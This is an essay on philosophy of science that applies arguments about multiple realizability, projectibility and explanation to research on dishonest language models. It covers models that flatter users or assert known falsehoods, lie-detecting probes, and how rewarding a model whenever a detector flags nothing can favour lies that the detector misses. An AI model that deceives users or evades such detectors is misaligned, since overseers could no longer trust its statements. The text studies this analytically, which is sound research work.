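1. Many observations of $F$s that are $G$ make "all $F$s are $G$" well confirmed.
2. Anything that is $F$ is also $F$-or-$H$, so the same observations are positive instances of "everything that is $F$ or $H$ is $G$".
3. If every disjunction is projectible, this second generalization is well confirmed too.
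4. The second generalization implies "all $H$s are $G$".
5. Anything that follows from a well confirmed statement is well confirmed.
6. So "all $H$s are $G$" is well confirmed, although nobody has observed a single $H$.

Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the proof with 50,000 patients whose arthritis improved with ibuprofen. Each patient has arthritis, and therefore has arthritis or lupus. If "arthritis or lupus" were projectible, these records would be good evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though none of the patients has lupus.

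Kim objects only to disjunctions whose members aren't similar in the way that matters. He agrees that any kind can be split in two and still support laws. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but "emeralds are green" is still a law because the two groups are similar in the way that matters, so "African or non-African emerald" is just a long name for a single kind.

### Testing the confirmation principle

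The fifth step of the proof is the most open to doubt, and whether it is true depends on what "confirmed" means. Suppose a doctor initially gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis and 0.3 to the same claim about lupus, and treats the two as independent. The probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The data from the 50,000 patients then raise the probability of the arthritis claim to 0.98, which raises the probability that both are true to about 0.29 but leaves the probability of the lupus claim at 0.3.

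If confirming a claim means raising its probability, step 5 is false, because the evidence has almost doubled the probability of the joint claim without affecting the lupus claim that follows from it. Kim avoids this reading by saying in a note that he isn't claiming that evidence for a statement is always evidence for whatever it implies, a principle philosophers dispute. If a well confirmed claim is instead one that is highly probable given the evidence, step 5 is true, since a statement's consequences are always at least as probable as the statement. But then the arthritis data can't make the joint claim well confirmed, because its probability can't exceed 0.3 however many arthritis patients the doctor sees. So the data do not project to the disjunction, as Kim wanted to show.

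Block considers the same difficulty through what philosophers call the tacking paradox. If a theory predicts an observation, the observation seems to support the theory. But if we add any unrelated claim to the theory, the enlarged theory makes the same prediction, so the observation seems to support the enlarged theory, including the unrelated claim. Block avoids this result by requiring that evidence for a generalization support all of it and not just a part. He admits that it is a short step from this requirement to Kim's conclusion that heterogeneous disjunctions aren't projectible. The proof therefore makes a judgment about relevance explicit but doesn't give an independent reason for it.

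The result of the calculation depended entirely on the assumption that the two claims are independent. Lupus often inflames the joints, so a doctor who knew this would treat success with arthritis as some reason for optimism about lupus. Kim's proof doesn't rule this out. It shows that we can't project over a disjunction merely because it is a disjunction of properties. We still have to find out which disjunctions have members that are similar enough.

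Kim's jade example also depends on an unlucky sample. If 20% of all jade were nephrite and someone drew 50 pieces at random from the whole supply, the chance of drawing no nephrite would be $0.8^{50}$, or about one in 70,000. A random sample can support conclusions about a population, even one whose members have nothing in common, but it has to come from that population. No sample can include AI models that don't exist yet, so researchers who want to draw conclusions about future models need some reason to think that those models' mechanisms will resemble the ones already studied.

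### The kinds dilemma

Kim thinks pain is in the same position as jade. Suppose psychologists have shown that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim says the psychologists shouldn't expect the same of Martians whose pain has a very different physical basis, because the regularity holds in humans due to how human brains are wired, and Martian brains are wired differently.

This leads to a dilemma for defenders of multiple realizability. Pain and the disjunction of its realizers apply by law to the same creatures, so it seems that one is projectible if and only if the other is. Block points out that Kim needs an objective notion of evidence here, because someone who didn't know that the two coincide could reasonably expect one in a new case without expecting the other. On an objective notion, evidence that supports projecting one also supports projecting the other, whether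 or not anyone knows it.

If pain and the disjunction of its realizers are both kinds, a law that connects them connects a kind to a kind, and Fodor's objection to reducing psychology disappears. If neither is a kind, there is no general science of pain. Kim finds the second option more convincing. There would be separate theories of human pain and reptilian pain, just as there are theories of jadeite and nephrite but no need for a theory of jade. He doesn't conclude that psychology is a pseudo-science like astrology, because each of these narrower theories would have a physical basis. Applied to AI, this option would allow findings about honesty in particular types of model, but not about honesty as such.

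Fodor had suggested an answer in 1974. He observed that replacing a term in a sentence beginning "it is a law that" with another term that applies to the same things can make a true sentence false. Pain could then appear in laws even if the disjunction of its realizers did not. Kim replies that this only identifies where pain and the disjunction might differ, without explaining the difference.

### Fodor's open disjunctions

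As Block reports the argument, Fodor's *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997) distinguishes between closed and open disjunctions. Jade is closed, because only the substances that are jade in the actual world could be jade in any possible world. Glass treated to look and behave like jade still wouldn't be jade. The disjunction of pain's realizers is open, because silicon creatures could have pains even if none ever exist. Fodor thinks Kim overlooks this difference when he argues from jade to pain.

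Block answers that the difference makes Kim's argument stronger. If samples of jadeite don't support conclusions about nephrite, a single familiar mineral, then human pains can hardly support conclusions about an unlimited variety of possible creatures. Honesty, too, could be realized by an unlimited variety of mechanisms.

The distinction does help Fodor with a different point. Since the functional definition determines what belongs on an open list, a law about pain would have to hold because of something other than the list. Fodor thought that such laws could exist, and that whether they do is not for philosophers to decide. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, quotes him as writing that only God decides whether there are laws about pains and whether those pains are multiply realized. Loewer says Fodor wavers between a claim about what people can know and a claim about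 what the world is like, and he calls the second "immensely implausible". Fodor may be right that nobody can rule out such laws in advance, but that isn't a reason to expect any.

### McClamrock on partial similarity

Another of Kim's arguments against treating pain as a kind relies on causes instead of evidence. He assumes that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of whatever realizes it, and that sciences group things by their causal powers. He concludes that pains with different realizers belong to different kinds.

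McClamrock (1993), in *Emergence Unscathed*, argues that there are two ways to read that conclusion. On the weaker reading, at least one way of grouping things by their causal powers separates pains with different realizers. This is true, because one can always group things by all of their powers. But to show that pain isn't a kind, Kim needs the much stronger claim that every causal grouping separates them. That doesn't follow, because scientists can group things by some of their powers and ignore the rest. For example, astronomers who study orbits classify bodies by mass, position and movement, regardless of their chemical composition or whether anything lives on them.

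The example of orbits may not convince Kim, who could say that mass is a basic physical property, not a role that different things fill. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that rigidity is a multiply realized property with laws of its own, since ice and glass are rigid because of different forces. Block imagines Kim giving a similar answer, that these laws concern ideal rigidity, which one can define by geometry alone. McClamrock's example of a variable in a computer program avoids this problem. While the program runs, the computer may move the variable between memory locations or from fast memory to disk, and may compress it. The variable's physical forms needn't share anything that distinguishes them from the forms of other variables, but programmers still make reliable generalizations about what happens when its value changes. McClamrock calls jade a "degenerate case" because it lacks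 this kind of higher-level organization.

He adds that identical parts can do different jobs. The same DNA sequence can be a different gene at a different position, and the same processor operation can record a carried digit in one program and add a letter to a line of text in another. So researchers who find a familiar circuit in a new model can't assume that it does the same job as in the old one.

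McClamrock shows that different realizers can belong to one causal kind, but not that further findings will carry over between them. Two mechanisms that make a model assert what it represents as false share that power by definition, but they may not both respond to the same steering or weaken with the same training. *The Subset View of Realization* lists projectibility among its five problems for the subset view. It suggests that scientists look for causal powers that cluster together projectibly, so someone still has to discover which ones do.

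### Block's Disney Principle

Block offers a reason to expect some clusters of this sort. His "Disney Principle" is that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but real teacups don't have enough structure for that. He also guesses, calling it a shot in the dark, that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think. Such limits make realizers more alike than a list of imaginary cases suggests, because everything that performs a function is subject to the same limits.

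Natural selection, learning and deliberate design are a second source of similarity. Block thinks that on their own they produce mostly superficial similarities, because they favour whatever works, regardless of how it works. Pens, for example, are alike in not dissolving in ink, but there is no deep science of pens. The similarities become more interesting when only a few designs would work. An eye must carry light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information in it, and few materials are transparent enough. Eyes that evolved separately should therefore share some principles.

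Block distinguishes D properties from realization properties on this basis. D properties, named for "design" and "Disney", result from selection, learning or design working within nature's limits. Realization properties are peculiarities of a particular physical basis. One of his examples comes from American pilots in the Second World War. In unpressurized planes, their sinuses expanded and brought back the pain of old dental work they had undergone without local anaesthetic. Evolution can hardly have selected for this, and there is little reason to expect it in a creature with a different nervous system, unless the creature inherited it from an ancestor it shares with us.

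His best example of a D property is a finding by the psychologist Roger Shepard about generalization. Someone who enjoys a new fruit will probably try another that resembles it, and the probability falls as the resemblance decreases. Shepard found that it falls roughly exponentially with distance $d$ in a psychological space where similar things are close together:

$$g(d) \approx e^{-kd}$$

If an animal generalizes half the time at one distance, it will do so about a quarter of the time at twice that distance. Shepard found the same curve in pigeons judging colours and people judging Morse code. He also showed that a good engineer would build in this curve, given some simple assumptions about a creature's needs and environment. Block thinks it should appear in the next evolved animal tested, and even in a general-purpose artificial intelligence.

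It can be hard to know which group a property belongs to. Block considers whether pain distracts us because evolution favoured creatures that attend to their injuries, but someone with a sprained ankle running from a bear would do better to ignore the ankle. It is easy to invent an evolutionary explanation for almost any trait, and many traits are by-products of something else. The Disney Principle makes this less of a problem, because if every workable eye must have a certain feature, the feature will carry over whether or not selection favoured it for its own sake. But Block admits that nobody knows how strict nature's limits are, or therefore how far Kim is right.

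### Kinds by degrees

Block concludes that it is a mistake to ask whether a property is projectible without saying what one wants to project. Findings about generalization carry over well from one perceiving creature to another, much better than findings about phantom sensations after an amputation. He makes the same point about grue with an example from Donald Davidson. An emerire is an emerald if someone discovered it before 2000 and a sapphire otherwise. "All emeralds are grue" is not projectible, but "all emerires are grue" arguably is, since we expect old emeralds to be green and new sapphires to be blue. Projectibility therefore seems to belong to whole hypotheses rather than single properties.

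Similarity also comes in degrees, and so does being a kind. Block thinks a million green pieces of jadeite are still some evidence that nephrite is green. Both minerals count as jade partly because they look alike, and there are probably a limited number of ways to make a stone that looks like jade.

Block can therefore accept that pain and the disjunction of its realizers have the same status as kinds without choosing either side of the dilemma. Both are kinds to a high degree for predictions about D properties and to a lower degree for predictions about realization properties. On this view, there is no general fact about whether pain reduces to physics. Block acknowledges a drawback. If kinds come in degrees and causation doesn't, being a kind can't be what makes a property a cause.

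Block's answer is more useful than a verdict on whether dishonesty is a kind, because it lets researchers ask which findings about dishonest models are likely to carry over, and to which other models. But he gives no way to measure the degrees, and a researcher who has studied only one mechanism could easily mistake a peculiarity of it for a general limit.

### What training could make projectible

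Block was writing about evolved creatures and didn't discuss how neural networks learn, but his argument seems to apply to them, since training also selects for what works within the limits of a design. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its score on a set of examples, and the score usually depends only on the model's outputs. The most direct D properties of a network are therefore its behaviours in situations like those in training. If human raters reward flattery, the next model they train is likely to flatter, whatever its internal mechanism.

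Internal features carry over less directly, because training rewards them only through their effects on outputs, but some are unavoidable. Suppose a model contradicts false claims when the user is an expert but not when the user is a beginner. Its internal states must differ between true and false claims, or it couldn't treat them differently for the expert. This requirement applies to any architecture, but it doesn't determine where the difference is or whether a simple probe could read it.

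A model that agrees with every user doesn't need such a difference to agree. If it has one anyway, as the misreporting model in the Sydney example does, the difference probably exists because the model needed it for other tasks, such as answering factual questions correctly. Such differences should be common among language models, since developers train almost all of them to get facts right, but much less common for topics on which models have had little factual training.

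Realization properties of a network would include the numbering of the attention heads that a mechanism uses, the exact direction of a signal in activation space, and accidental side effects on the model's tone. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect two separate runs to match on these details. Networks with a common ancestor can share them, however, as related animals can. Common ancestry would explain why Pandey found the same shared heads in both versions of Llama. Finding the same heads in a model that another company had trained from scratch would have been much more surprising.

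Training can also make a finding about one realizer less likely to carry over to others. If developers reward a model whenever a lie detector flags nothing, they favour both honesty and any way of lying that the detector misses. The signal that accompanied lies before this training might then be absent from the lies that remain.

### A probe and a second mechanism

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on such similarities. Suppose a probe catches 99% of the lies that a model tells through mechanism A, because it responds to a feature of that mechanism. Mechanism B also produces lies, and nobody has tested the probe on them. If B shares the feature, the probe will catch 99% of its lies as well, and if not, it will catch only 5%. Let $p$ be the probability that B shares the feature. The expected detection rate on B is then

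$$0.99p + 0.05(1-p)$$

If the feature seems specific to mechanism A, researchers might set $p$ at 0.2. The expected rate on B is then 0.198 + 0.040, or about 24%. If 70% of the model's lies come from A and 30% from B, the expected rate on all the lies is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.238, or about 76%. If the feature instead seems like something almost any mechanism for lying would need, researchers might set $p$ at 0.9. For the same probe, with the same 99% score on A, the expected rate is then about 90% on B and 96% on all the lies.

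The 24% is an average over two possibilities. The probe will catch either 99% of B's lies or 5% of them, and so either 99% or about 71% of the mixture. The mixture can also change. If developers retrained the model and eliminated mechanism A but not B, the share of lies the probe is expected to catch would fall from 76% to 24% without any change to the probe.

More tests on mechanism A wouldn't help with any of this. A thousand more of its lies would leave $p$ at 0.2, just as more jadeite would tell us little about nephrite. A few lies from mechanism B would be far more informative, provided that researchers could show, for example by ablation, that B had produced them. If the probe caught one, $p$ would rise from 0.2 to

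$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.99}{0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.83$$

If it caught a second, independent one, $p$ would reach about 0.99. If it missed the first, $p$ would fall below 0.003.

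## Whether a disjunction of mechanisms explains anything

Researchers could list every mechanism behind dishonesty, and know which findings carry over between them, without explaining why a model gave a false answer. Critics make this complaint for opposite reasons. Some say the disjunction adds nothing to a description of the mechanism that was at work. If an engineer already knows that a late stage of processing turned a detected falsehood into agreement, they learn nothing more from hearing that either this stage or some other mechanism was active. Others say the disjunction is too detailed, and that a list of circuits hides what a psychological description makes obvious, such as that the model was telling the user what the user wanted to hear.

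### Causal powers and the mechanism at work

The best support for the complaint that the disjunction adds nothing is Kim's assumption that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of whatever realizes it. This assumption, which he calls the Causal Inheritance Principle, covers only individual instances, not pain in general. He argues that anyone who rejects it has to accept causal powers that "magically emerge" at a higher level, with no basis at lower levels. Pain could then affect neurons in ways that physics couldn't account for, which he thinks no serious physicalist would tolerate.

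In the Sydney example, the late stage of the misreporting model, together with whatever else that stage needs to work, realizes the dishonesty. By Kim's principle, this instance of dishonesty can do exactly what that machinery can do. The indifferent model's mechanism isn't active here, so including it in the disjunction doesn't make it a cause of the answer.

However, the principle doesn't imply that dishonesty has no effects. If an instance of dishonesty has the same powers as the late stage, it can produce agreement, but it has no further powers. The argument applies equally to the functional property and the disjunction, so it gives no reason to prefer either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim argues that physicalists who accept multiple realizability must either deny that mental properties make a causal difference or identify them with physical ones. Identifying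 a mental property with the disjunction of its physical realizers is one way to take the second option.

Rejecting the principle instead might not help. Hannikainen (2010) argues that a mental property inherits causal powers only under stricter conditions than those in the usual versions of the principle. He concludes that mental properties may have no effects if physicalism and multiple realizability are both true.

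Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, gives a way to express the redundancy in probabilities. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, $A_1$ or $A_2$, which occur nowhere else. Let $P$ be smoking and $Q$ be lung cancer. The risk for smokers in general is an average of the risks from the two ingredients, weighted by how common each one is:

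$$\Pr(Q \mid P) = \Pr(Q \mid A_1)\Pr(A_1 \mid P) + \Pr(Q \mid A_2)\Pr(A_2 \mid P)$$

Suppose 60% of smokers inhale the first ingredient, which carries a 20% risk, and 40% inhale the second, which carries a 5% risk. The risk for smokers in general is then 0.12 + 0.02, or 14%. A doctor who learns that a patient who smokes inhaled the first ingredient should raise the estimate from 14% to 20%. A doctor who already knew which ingredient the patient inhaled would learn nothing from hearing that the patient smokes, or that the patient inhaled one ingredient or the other.

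Sober denies that this is a reason to withdraw the more general claim. "Smoking caused the cancer" and "the first ingredient caused the cancer" are not rivals, since both can be true. Scientists often accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do, but Sober thinks it is a mistake to use the same method again to discard a well-supported claim just because another true claim makes it unnecessary. An engineer who has found the late stage can still say that the model is dishonest.

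Still, the disjunction is mainly useful to someone who doesn't yet know which mechanism was active. For that person, "mechanism 1 or mechanism 2" accurately states what they know so far about the cause. Once an experiment has identified the mechanism behind a particular answer, the disjunction adds nothing to the explanation of that answer.

### Putnam's peg and Mary's ice cream

The complaint about excessive detail goes back to an example of Putnam's, which Jaworski and Sober both discuss. A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. This is because the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg is narrower than the square hole, but the diagonal of its face, about 1.33 inches, is wider than the round hole.

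One could also describe the peg and the board as two clouds of particles, give the position and velocity of every particle at some moment, and use the laws of physics to derive that one cloud passes through one region and not another. Putnam thought this derivation was either no explanation or a terrible one, because it leaves out the relation between the shapes. It also applies to only one arrangement of particles, whereas the geometrical explanation works for pegs of any rigid material.

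The peg example involves too much physical detail but no disjunction. Jaworski quotes an example with a disjunction from Pereboom and Kornblith's *The metaphysics of irreducibility* (1991). Mary walks down the street to buy an ice-cream cone. We normally explain this by saying that she wanted one and believed she could buy one there. Suppose someone instead says that if Mary is in physical state $P_1$, or $P_2$, or $P_3$, and so on, she will move along a certain trajectory. Pereboom and Kornblith say that this doesn't satisfy our interest in explanation, and Jaworski agrees.

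A 1984 example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn relies less on what people find satisfying. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells it, a pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, rushes to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what he saw and what he intends can predict that he will dial another 1. A physiological explanation would connect one way of learning the emergency number, one way of noticing the accident and one series of muscle contractions. There may be infinitely many such combinations, and they may have little in common physiologically. A complete disjunction of them would allow the same prediction, but nobody could compile it without already knowing that each combination was a way of calling for help.

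Critics sometimes conclude that only the higher-level science can capture the pattern, but Sober distinguishes describing a pattern from explaining it. He admits that a disjunction is a poor way to say what things have in common. It would be a joke to say that pineapples and prime numbers are alike in that each is either a pineapple or a prime number. But even if we need psychological terms to state that people who witness accidents call for help, a lower-level science could still explain why they do.

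### Jaworski's three premises

Jaworski reconstructs the argument behind Mary's case from three premises.

1. Laws are explanatory.
2. A generalization is explanatory only if it can contribute to relevant derivations, which pick out the factors that matter to what we want to explain.
3. Generalizations about disjunctions of realizers can't contribute to relevant derivations.

If all three premises are true, then no generalization about a disjunction of realizers is a law, and such disjunctions can't appear in the bridge laws that a reduction requires. Jaworski accepts the first two premises and raises two objections to the third.

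Jaworski asks what is wrong with the list of Mary's physical states. The problem could be that the list is disjunctive, that it is open-ended, or that it is written in physical vocabulary. A single detailed description of Mary's neurons and muscles has no "or" in it, but it is just as unsatisfying as an explanation of why she went out. A list of possible motives is disjunctive but not physical: Mary wants ice cream, or she thinks people are spying on her and wants them to believe she enjoys ice cream, or she wants an excuse to see Pedro, the ice-cream man. Jaworski thinks it is less obvious that this list fails to explain her walk. He also cites Plato's *Phaedo*, in which Socrates complains about explanations of why he is sitting in prison that mention his bones and sinews but not his reasons.

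These comparisons suggest that physical vocabulary alone makes the explanation unsatisfying. But if physical vocabulary made every derivation irrelevant, physical generalizations would never explain anything, which is absurd. Defenders of the argument could claim only that disjunctions of realizers can't explain particular psychological facts, such as Mary's walk. That wouldn't block a reduction, because the disjunctions might still appear in laws that aren't psychological.

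The list of motives is a weak example, however. When someone says "because she wants ice cream, or perhaps because she wants to see Pedro", we usually take the speaker to be unsure which motive Mary had. If we learned that she wanted to see Pedro, we would drop the rest of the list. The "or" therefore weakens the explanation somewhat even when every alternative is psychological. Jaworski is right only that the "or" isn't the sole problem with the list of Mary's physical states.

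His point about vocabulary matters more for neural networks. Someone who asks why Mary went out normally wants to know her reasons, so a description of her neurons seems irrelevant. A researcher who wants to stop a model from agreeing with false claims needs to know which components to change, so a description of those components is relevant, even though it would be useless in ordinary conversation.

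Jaworski's other objection is that standards of relevance vary with context. He imagines aliens who give us a complete physical theory that predicts everything our present theories do and more, with fewer basic principles. We might be content to know that its derivations work without an intuitive grasp of how. He says nobody seriously doubts that chemistry reduces to physics, though quantum mechanics is too complex to make the laws of chemistry intuitive. Perhaps a derivation from a disjunction of realizers would also satisfy us when our aim is to reduce psychology, even if it would never satisfy someone who asked about Mary.

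This objection greatly lowers the standard for explanation. Jaworski himself notes that not every derivation from laws is an explanation, so deriving a result from a disjunction can't be enough to explain it. He needs a reason why derivation alone should count as explanation in a complex reduction.

### Explaining laws and explaining single answers

Sober defends disjunctive derivations more directly. Fodor accepts the separate laws for each realizer that such a derivation uses, but he denies that its disjunctive premises are laws. He therefore denies that the derivation explains why the higher-level generalization is a law.

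Sober replies that Fodor doesn't dispute that the premises are necessary, and whatever follows from necessary premises is also necessary. He says his own sense of mystery subsides when he reads the derivation, despite all the "or"s. He also questions the claim that laws can't be disjunctive. For example, at a certain pressure, water boils if its temperature is above 100°C, which means that it boils if its temperature is 101°C, or 102°C, and so on. One could object that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas different realizers may work in different ways. Sober accepts this difference but doesn't see why it should prevent a disjunction from appearing in a law.

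Suppose researchers want to know why dishonest models tend to agree with their users' mistakes. They show how misreporting and indifference to the truth each lead to agreement, and give evidence that dishonesty has no other mechanisms. This would be a good explanation of the generalization. The accounts of the individual mechanisms provide most of it, but the disjunction contributes too, because without it nobody could tell that the explanation covered every case.

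This defence doesn't extend to a single false answer. When Sober discusses single events, he defends explanations that describe the realizer actually present, not ones that list every possible realizer. He says Putnam's story about particles may contain more detail than most people want, but it still explains why the peg went through one hole and not the other. Saying that the peg went through because it was green would explain nothing, because the colour had no causal role. Sober thinks general and detailed explanations have different virtues, and that the choice between them is a matter of taste.

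That underestimates how much a person's purpose can settle. In Sober's cancer example, the two ingredients might lead to different tumours that respond to different treatments. A doctor choosing a treatment would then need to know which ingredient was responsible, while someone designing an anti-smoking campaign would not. In *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, Ross objects to Sober on other grounds, arguing that Sober's causal framework leaves out important aspects of multiple realizability. Once corrected, Ross argues, the framework reveals a common kind of causal complexity in biology that poses a problem for reductive explanation.

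### Causes that are neither too specific nor too general

Some philosophers think there is an objective answer to how much detail an explanation should contain. In 1992, Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning roughly that it should be specific enough to produce the effect and no more specific. Jim Woodward later added this idea to his interventionist theory, according to which one thing causes another if an ideal manipulation of the first would change the second in some circumstances.

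Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, examines Woodward's version using an example from Yablo. A pigeon is trained to peck at red targets of any shade, and it pecks at a scarlet one. Woodward thinks it is better to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too. He wants each change in the cause to produce a change in the effect.

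A disjunction of mechanisms seems to do well by this standard. If either of two mechanisms would make a model agree that the capital is Sydney, giving the disjunction instead of naming only one of them is like saying that the target was red instead of scarlet. The disjunction would be the better explanation because it leaves out a detail that made no difference to the answer.

Franklin-Hall argues that the standard doesn't favour red over scarlet. If we compare a scarlet target with a cyan one, the pigeon pecks at the first and not at the second, so the difference in the cause matches the difference in the effect exactly. We could exclude this comparison by requiring the alternatives to cover every way in which the pecking might come about or fail to. Red would then be a better explanation than scarlet, but a more general explanation would be better still. If the pigeon would also peck when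 someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum, the best explanation would be that it saw red, was fed, was tickled or had its cerebellum stimulated.

The same standard would require ecologists to explain a shortage of rabbits by saying that there were more foxes, a flood, hunters, rabbit influenza, or an earthquake. It would not select the disjunction of dishonest mechanisms as the cause of the false answer about Australia. A model could also say "Sydney" because its training data contained the mistake or because the random choice among likely next words went badly, so the cause would have to include those possibilities.

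Woodward also values stability, and a causal relation is more stable if it needs fewer background conditions. A red target leads to pecking only if there is enough light and the pigeon's visual pathway is intact. The long disjunction needs those conditions and also whatever the other routes to pecking require, so stability seems to favour the shorter explanation. Franklin-Hall avoids this problem by adding the necessary conditions to each alternative. The cause becomes a red target with enough light and an intact visual pathway, or food with whatever conditions that route needs, and so on. This expanded disjunction satisfies every requirement so far, since nothing in the background could disrupt it, but it explains very little about why the pigeon pecked on this occasion.

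Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need to restrict what can count as a variable, because they allow almost anything with at least two possible values. One restriction would admit only properties that mark natural divisions in the world, but this requires the kind of metaphysics that Woodward wants to avoid. John Campbell suggests preferring variables that we can manipulate. Psychological explanations of behaviour would then usually be preferred, because it is easier to influence people by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons. Franklin-Hall objects that explanations would then depend on the tools available at the time. With AI models, they would even depend on who wants the explanation. A researcher who has a model's weights can silence a component about as easily as rewrite a prompt, but a person using the same model through a chat window can change only the prompt.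 The same false answer could then have a different best explanation for each of them, which would be odd.

Michael Strevens, whom Franklin-Hall lists among the defenders of high-level explanation, uses a restriction he calls cohesion. Roughly, an abstract description of a cause is acceptable only if the different ways of satisfying it produce the effect through similar causal processes. "Red" is cohesive because every shade of red affects the pigeon through its eyes, but the long disjunction is not, because food and tickling work through other pathways.

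The cohesion test excludes heterogeneous disjunctions of mechanisms but permits others. Two circuits that each stop a detected falsehood from reaching the answer could form a cohesive pair even if they had different weights. Misreporting and indifference would not, because the indifferent model has no detected falsehood to stop. If dishonesty covers both, the test makes it harder to treat dishonesty as a cause. Causal similarity presumably comes in degrees, as Block said of kinds, so there may be no sharp line between cohesive and non-cohesive descriptions.

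Other proposals rely on a balance instead of a restriction. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies to Franklin-Hall that interventionism can account for our preference for moderately abstract explanations, because such explanations balance specificity and generality. Franklin-Hall, in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, suggests that a good explanation cites causes that take little detail to describe but make the event much more stable.

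### Dishonesty and dormitive power

A functional explanation avoids the list of mechanisms, but it may be empty for a different reason. Molière mocked the idea that opium makes people drowsy because it has a "dormitive" power, which just means a power to make people drowsy. "The model lied because it is dishonest" seems similar. If "dishonest" only means having a tendency to lie, the explanation repeats that the model lied and adds only that the lie wasn't a one-off.

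Even an explanation of this sort can rule something out. If we learn that a man fell asleep because of opium's dormitive power, we know that he didn't fall asleep simply because he had been up all night. Similarly, if a model said something false because it is dishonest, it wasn't making a sincere mistake. The working definition of honesty adds a little more, because it concerns why the model asserts things, not just how often they are false. If a model is dishonest in this sense, its answers depend on something other than what it represents as true, but the definition doesn't specify what.

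Mary's desire and belief explain much more than this, although they are functional states too. They are separate states that combine to produce an action, so we can work out what would happen if one changed. If Mary still wanted ice cream but learned that the shop had closed, she would probably go somewhere else. The pedestrian's knowledge and intentions let us predict his next digit in the same way. But "dishonest" refers to a single disposition, with no specified second state for it to combine with.

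A better functional explanation of the false answer would be that the model represented the claim as false but chose the reply the user was most likely to approve of. This explanation doesn't mention any circuit, and many mechanisms could satisfy it. But it refers to two states and a relation between them, and it implies that the model would have corrected the user if the user had seemed to want a correction. Researchers would still have to show that the two states correspond to something in the network, which is the purpose of tests of causal abstraction.

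A multiply realized property can be useful in explanations. Sober's example from biology is evolutionary fitness, which depends on very different physical traits in different organisms. "It survived because it was fit" is close to a dormitive explanation, but models of how altruism evolves explain results that a list of physical traits would not, because they connect fitness with other quantities. For honesty to be explanatory in the same way, researchers would need a theory that connected it with other properties of an AI model, such as what the model represents and how its developers rewarded it.

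### Three explanations of one false answer

Suppose the misreporting model has just agreed with a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The model detected the falsehood, but a late stage, which I will call the override, made it agree anyway. The indifferent model uses a different mechanism, which I will call matching, that fits the answer to whatever the user seems to want. Assume both mechanisms respond to any opinion a user states about a capital city. We could explain the misreporting model's answer by citing the override, by citing the disjunction of the override and matching, or by saying that the model is dishonest. All three explanations are true here, but they support different predictions about what would happen if researchers intervened.

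| Intervention | The override | The override or matching | Dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the override | The model corrects the user | The model corrects the user if the override was active, and still agrees if matching was | No definite prediction |
| Silence both mechanisms | The model corrects the user | The model stops agreeing | No definite prediction |
| Have the user say "Melbourne" instead | The model agrees | The model agrees | The model may say something false |

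Only the explanation that cites the override gives a definite prediction for every intervention. The explanation that cites dishonesty predicts poorly even for the change of city, because "dishonest" doesn't specify what the model's answers depend on. A narrower functional property would do better. If we said the model tells users what they want to hear, we could predict without looking inside it that it would agree about Melbourne, but we still wouldn't know which component to silence.

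If engineers intervened on dishonesty itself and made the model honest by whatever means, the model would correct the user, provided that it still represented Canberra as the capital. This prediction is true, but it follows almost entirely from the definition of honesty, so it gives the engineers little help. Similarly, advice to remove opium's dormitive power would give little help to a chemist who wanted to make opium less sedating.

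The disjunction becomes more useful if one model contains both mechanisms. Suppose matching is normally inactive but takes over when the override stops working. Researchers who knew only about the override would silence it and expect a correction, but the model would keep agreeing that the capital is Sydney. They might then wrongly conclude that the override had not produced the original answer. If they knew the disjunction, they would know to silence matching as well before drawing that conclusion.

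## When two mechanisms count as different realizers

The override and matching are easy to tell apart because only the override starts from a detected falsehood. Most mechanisms are harder to count. If two models override a detected falsehood with different attention heads, their mechanisms count as one realizer when we compare algorithms and two when we compare weights. The length of the disjunction could therefore depend on which comparison the writer chooses.

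### Matching the grain

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers of mind had exaggerated multiple realizability by describing minds coarsely and brains finely. "Hunger" is a coarse description that applies to both an octopus and a human, even though they look for food in very different ways. Philosophers then describe the two brains finely enough to notice any difference between them, and conclude that hunger has two realizers. If they described both minds and brains coarsely, the two animals might share a brain state as well as a psychological one, and if they described both finely, the animals might share neither. Either way, each type of psychological state could correspond to one type of brain state.

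Researchers can easily make the same mistake with AI models. "Both models agree with false claims" covers a wide range of behaviour, while "heads 3 and 7 in layer 12" picks out a small part of one network. Before concluding that agreement has two realizers, researchers should check whether the models agree in the same way. For example, one model might stop agreeing when the user sounds unsure, while the other continues.

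Even when psychological and neural properties are described at the same level of detail, they may not correspond one to one. In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett defend multiple realization with evidence about V1, an area of the brain that processes vision. The arrangement of cells that respond to lines at different angles varies from one macaque to another. Even in one adult animal, a small percentage of dendritic spines, the outgrowths where neurons receive signals, appear or disappear over several months. Aizawa and Gillett infer that many human psychological properties have different neural realizers in different people and in the same person at different times.

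They admit that neuroscientists can't yet connect these variations to differences in what the neurons can do, or to any particular psychological property. This is a serious gap, because if a new dendritic spine makes no difference to how an animal sees, it is odd to say that the animal now sees by a different mechanism.

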